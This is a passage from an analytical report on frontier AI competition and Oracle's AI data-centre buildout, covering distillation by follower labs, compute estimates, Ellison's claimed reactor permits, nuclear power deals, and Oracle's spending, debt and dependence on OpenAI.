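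Followers also depend on leaders more directly, through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. A small budget goes further this way because another company has already paid to develop the stronger model. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had.

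If followers save a lot of research by learning from leaders, they should use a larger share of their R&D compute for final training runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in three companies. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits it, but Z.ai's 12.3% isn't clearly different from OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

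The reply that cheaper training raises the standard as fast as it lowers the cost seems right for a company that wants to lead. It is less convincing for one that only wants to be "in the game", as Ellison put it. A model half a year behind the best can still attract many users, particularly if it costs less to run, and its developer may need to spend only a small fraction of $100 billion.

### Who is competing?

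Meta plans up to $145 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, but its results show that a large budget doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier. In October, it introduced its new models in *Muse Wonder* (2026) and claimed state-of-the-art results on tasks that a model carries out on a user's behalf. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives the standard Muse Wonder 44 points at its highest effort setting, two fewer than Kimi. The larger Muse Wonder Full came first on one of the nine tests, which involves reading professional documents. But it can't have scored above 50 overall in October, because Gemini scored 50 and ranked directly after five models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

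Only part of Meta's capital budget went into these models. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory had the equivalent of about 1.0 million H100s at the end of 2025. Anthropic had only a fifth more and now leads Meta by 14 points. Meta had made frontier AI its priority only a few months earlier, so it may still catch up. But the gap must come largely from something other than the number of chips.

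Epoch AI's estimates for the other three developers are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 615,000 for SpaceX. The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind, at 1.0 million to 2.5 million, may well have been ahead of OpenAI.

The number of competitors depends on the standard used. OpenAI and Anthropic held the top five places on the October index. Google is a clear third, and a looser standard would add Moonshot and Meta. Including SpaceX for its computing power makes six. Any of these counts fits Ellison's "handful", although Moonshot's inclusion suggests that cost isn't the only thing keeping the number small.

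New companies are still trying. Thinking Machines, an American start-up that launched in 2025, has a model that scores 31, about the same as Z.ai's. Newcomers may find it harder to get chips in future. The five largest developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic are adding it faster than the industry as a whole. In an example from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the total, grow a third faster than everyone else each year, and have about 80% within five years.

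A developer can rent all of this equipment, even from a rival. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic would rent SpaceX's whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX had built Colossus 1 for its own models. Renting saves Anthropic the wait for a new building, but Epoch AI thinks the company may be paying a large premium. Anthropic also depends on SpaceX being willing to renew the deal.

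Ellison allowed for one nation state among the competitors. All five developers on Epoch AI's list and all those behind the leading models on the index are companies. K2 Horizon, which scores 18, is the closest to a state entry in Artificial Analysis' open-weight comparison. It comes from the Institute of Foundation Models, which belongs to a university founded by the government of Abu Dhabi. A government could be training a stronger model in secret, which would not appear on either list. Several governments also support their national companies with money or chips, but that is different from openly competing with a frontier model of their own.

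## What became of Oracle's gigawatt data centres and the three reactors?

Oracle has nearly finished a data-centre campus of more than a gigawatt at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI has already trained a frontier model. The campus runs on grid electricity and natural gas. There has been no public progress on the three nuclear reactors that Ellison described in September 2024, and the US nuclear regulator had not issued the permits he mentioned. Oracle's capital expenditure since then has passed $100 billion, much of it to serve OpenAI, and investors doubt whether OpenAI can pay.

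### Ellison's account of the reactors

Ellison told analysts on Oracle's September 2024 call that the company had 162 cloud data centres "live and under construction". He said the largest would draw 800 megawatts and that Oracle would soon start building sites of more than a gigawatt. Minutes earlier, Safra Catz had said that Oracle had 85 cloud regions live and another 77 planned, which adds up to 162. Ellison seems to have counted the planned sites as under construction, and later in the call he said "we have 162 data centers now".

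Ellison said Oracle was designing a data centre "north of the gigawatt" and had found a location with power. He warned that the news about the reactors would sound "really bizarre". "They've already got building permits for three nuclear reactors," he said. He was referring to small modular reactors, which each produce up to about 300 megawatts of electricity and which their makers intend to build mostly in factories.

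Ellison didn't say who "they" were. He most likely meant the site's owner or a power company, because he used "we" for Oracle in the sentences before and after. But several outlets reported that Oracle itself had the permits.

### Did anyone have such permits?

When Ellison spoke, nobody in the United States had permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build three small reactors that could power a data centre. A company needs either a construction permit or a combined licence that also covers operation. The only small reactor of the new generation with a construction permit was Hermes, a test reactor that Kairos Power is building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which will produce heat but no electricity. NuScale, another American developer, had NRC approval for a reactor design, but that doesn't allow anyone to build one at a particular site. The Utah utilities behind the first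 NuScale plant had cancelled it in 2023.

The NRC has issued more permits since, including one in March 2026 for TerraPower's 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming. A week after the call, it also permitted a research reactor at a university in Abilene, which will produce only about a megawatt of heat. None of these matches a site that already had three permits in early September 2024.

Ellison may have meant something weaker than permission to build. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had held an early site permit for small reactors at Clinch River since 2019. That permit establishes that a location is suitable, but the owner still needs permission to build. Someone who had heard about a site like that could easily have called its paperwork "building permits". But Clinch River has no known link to Oracle, and Ellison didn't say his site was in the United States.

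Three small modular reactors of the usual size, 300 megawatts each, would produce 900 megawatts, at least 100 short of what the data centre would need. While one was shut down for refuelling, the site would have no more than 600. Oracle would therefore have needed gas or a grid connection as well. Some companies also use the name for larger machines, such as Rolls-Royce's 470-megawatt design, and three of those would be enough.

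Ellison did not name the site on the call, and Oracle doesn't appear to have mentioned the reactors again in its announcements. The project may still have existed, since data-centre companies consider many sites privately and drop most of them, and Ellison had described only a design.

### What Oracle built instead

In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI over four years. That July, Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI. Scott (2026) reports in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* that the contract is worth $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion a year for each gigawatt.

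Abilene, the first Stargate site, has eight buildings with a combined capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. Crusoe built them and Oracle equips them. On 20 November 2026, Oracle said that the campus was nearly complete and that "Astra-6" (presumably GPT-6 Astra) had been trained there. Ellison was right that Oracle would soon be building on this scale.

Oracle's next gigawatt campus is in neighbouring Shackelford County. The same statement describes it as "fully permitted". Oracle expects to hand over racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips there within weeks. Other large sites for OpenAI are in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan.

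Most of the new generating equipment for these sites runs on gas. Abilene's own turbines can produce about 360 megawatts, less than a third of what the campus can draw. The Texas grid supplies the rest. In October 2025 VoltaGrid, a company that installs gas generators, announced a deal to provide 2.3 gigawatts for Oracle's AI data centres. Oracle also uses fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. The fuel cells still emit carbon dioxide, but they pollute the local air less than turbines do.

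The main reason for choosing gas was speed. Bloom said in 2025 that it could power an entire data centre within 90 days. The NRC took about two years to review Hermes, a test reactor without a generator, and building a power reactor takes several years more. OpenAI's payments under the $300 billion contract were due to begin in 2027, and Oracle couldn't collect them without electricity to run the chips. A reactor would almost certainly not have been running by then, even if its owner had applied for a permit in September 2024.

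Gas power has also faced delays. The New Mexico campus is meant to generate its own electricity, and in 2026 Oracle decided to use Bloom's fuel cells instead of the turbines it had planned. The site still needs a gas pipeline, which is late, and air permits, which were pending.

### A share of an old nuclear plant

Oracle eventually made a nuclear deal, but for much less power. On 2 October 2026 it agreed to take 10% to 20% of the output of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, or 125 to 250 megawatts, according to Scott (2026) in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Locks In Nuclear Power Deal*. Even 250 megawatts would meet only a quarter of a gigawatt campus's needs.

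The deal adds no new generating capacity. Point Beach's two reactors began commercial operation in 1970 and 1973 (World Nuclear News, *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations*, 2026). The local utility, We Energies, has to buy electricity from the plant at rising prices. Oracle will take on some of that cost, sparing the utility's other customers (Conway, *We Energies agreement with Oracle expected to save customers approximately $300 million*, 2026). Wisconsin's Public Service Commission still has to approve the arrangement.

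State regulators had already required Oracle to put up collateral before it could receive power in Wisconsin. If a data centre closes, a utility's other customers could have to pay for any power plants and lines built for it. In WisBusiness' *WEC Energy Group CEO confident Oracle will meet collateral requirements* (2026), the head of We Energies' parent company said in July that he did not expect the collateral requirement to be a long-term problem.

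Oracle's rivals have bought more nuclear power, and they too have mostly turned to existing plants. Google's agreement with the power company Constellation will pay for improvements at 11 reactors, adding 890 megawatts in all, almost exactly what Ellison's three reactors would have produced. World Nuclear News reports that the first of this capacity should arrive by 2028. Amazon is backing Cascade, a project closer to what Ellison described. The Washington State plant could eventually have twelve small reactors and produce 960 megawatts, and Amazon has the right to buy the first 320. But as of 30 November 2026 the NRC had received no permit application for it, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026).

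### More than $100 billion in two years

Catz said on the 2024 call that Oracle's capital expenditure in fiscal 2025, the year to May 2025, would be double the previous year's $6.9 billion, or about $14 billion. Oracle actually spent $21.2 billion. In fiscal 2026 it spent $55.7 billion, $5.7 billion more than it had told investors to expect (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). It spent another $28.5 billion in the next quarter, from June to August 2026.

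Oracle's capital expenditure from September 2024 to August 2026 comes to about $103 billion. This is close to Ellison's $100 billion only by coincidence, because it is one supplier's spending on all its customers. It also excludes much of the cost of the buildings, which Oracle often rents. In December 2025 Oracle disclosed $248 billion of leases that had yet to begin, nearly all for data centres, with terms of 15 to 19 years.

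The table compares the quarter Oracle reported on the 2024 call with the same quarter two years later. The recent figures are from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026).

| | June to August 2024 | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $2.3 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue | $2.2 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Total revenue | $13.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
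| Free cash flow | $5.1 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| Contracted future revenue | $99 billion | $664 billion |

Oracle's capital expenditure grew twelvefold, while revenue from cloud infrastructure, its business of renting out computers, a little more than tripled. Some of that gap is normal, since Oracle has to buy and install chips before it can rent them out.

Oracle's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital expenditure, was about minus $24 billion in fiscal 2026. The latest quarter looks surprisingly good by comparison. If free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion after $28.5 billion of capital expenditure, operations brought in $23.1 billion, more than Oracle's revenue for the quarter. Customers probably paid for some of their computing in advance, and Oracle could also have put off paying some of its own bills. It can't count on either happening every quarter.

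Oracle has borrowed to cover the shortfall and owes about $125 billion. At an investor day on 28 October 2026, it said it would raise no more than $20 billion of new debt and equity through May 2030, and that capital expenditure would peak before fiscal 2029 (Prior, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Adds $40 Billion In Market Value*). It forecast about $30 billion of free cash flow for fiscal 2029. The shares rose about 11% that day, to roughly $144.

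Within a month, Oracle had raised $20 billion (Dina's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026)). It sold shares and bonds to raise the money, and is also relying on vendor financing, in which suppliers let a customer pay later (EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026)). In its November statement, Oracle called this its final capital raise and said it had all the money it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract. But it doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027. If building costs more than planned or a large customer pays late before then, Oracle will have to break its promise to investors and raise more capital, cut its spending, or use more vendor financing.

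### Strong demand from a few customers

Ellison mainly argued on the call that demand for computing would keep growing, and Oracle's order book supports him. Contracted future revenue is nearly seven times what it was in September 2024, far more than fears of an AI bubble at the time would have suggested. Without the entire $300 billion OpenAI contract, it would still be $364 billion, almost four times the 2024 figure. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the latest quarter. In September 2026 Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said the company was speeding up the delivery of AI capacity (Kovar (2026), *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps*).

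Most of those orders are for later years, however. In 2024 Oracle expected to recognise 38% of its contracted revenue, or about $38 billion, within twelve months. According to *Live: Will Oracle Smash Q1 Earnings Tonight?* (Richmond, 2026), the share had fallen to 12% by the summer of 2026, or about $77 billion of the $638 billion total. The total had grown more than sixfold, but the part due within a year had only doubled.

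About 45% of the $664 billion also depends on OpenAI, if that figure still includes OpenAI's whole contract. The contract averages $60 billion a year, well over half the revenue OpenAI expects in 2027, and OpenAI also has to pay other suppliers and its own staff. The contract runs for five years, but many of Oracle's data-centre leases run for at least fifteen.

Oracle could rent the computers to someone else if OpenAI failed to pay. That would probably be easy now, since Anthropic has been paying high prices for computing at short notice. But the most likely reasons for OpenAI to run out of money are that customers spend less on AI than it expected or that investors lose interest, and either would probably hurt other developers too. Oracle would then be looking for new tenants while those developers were cutting back and its chips were losing value.

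Oracle's shares fell by more than 9% on 4 December 2026, to below $100, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly than expected (自由時報, *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險*, 2026). They had lost about half their value since the start of the year and roughly 30% since the investor day. Oracle is due to report its next quarterly results later in December.
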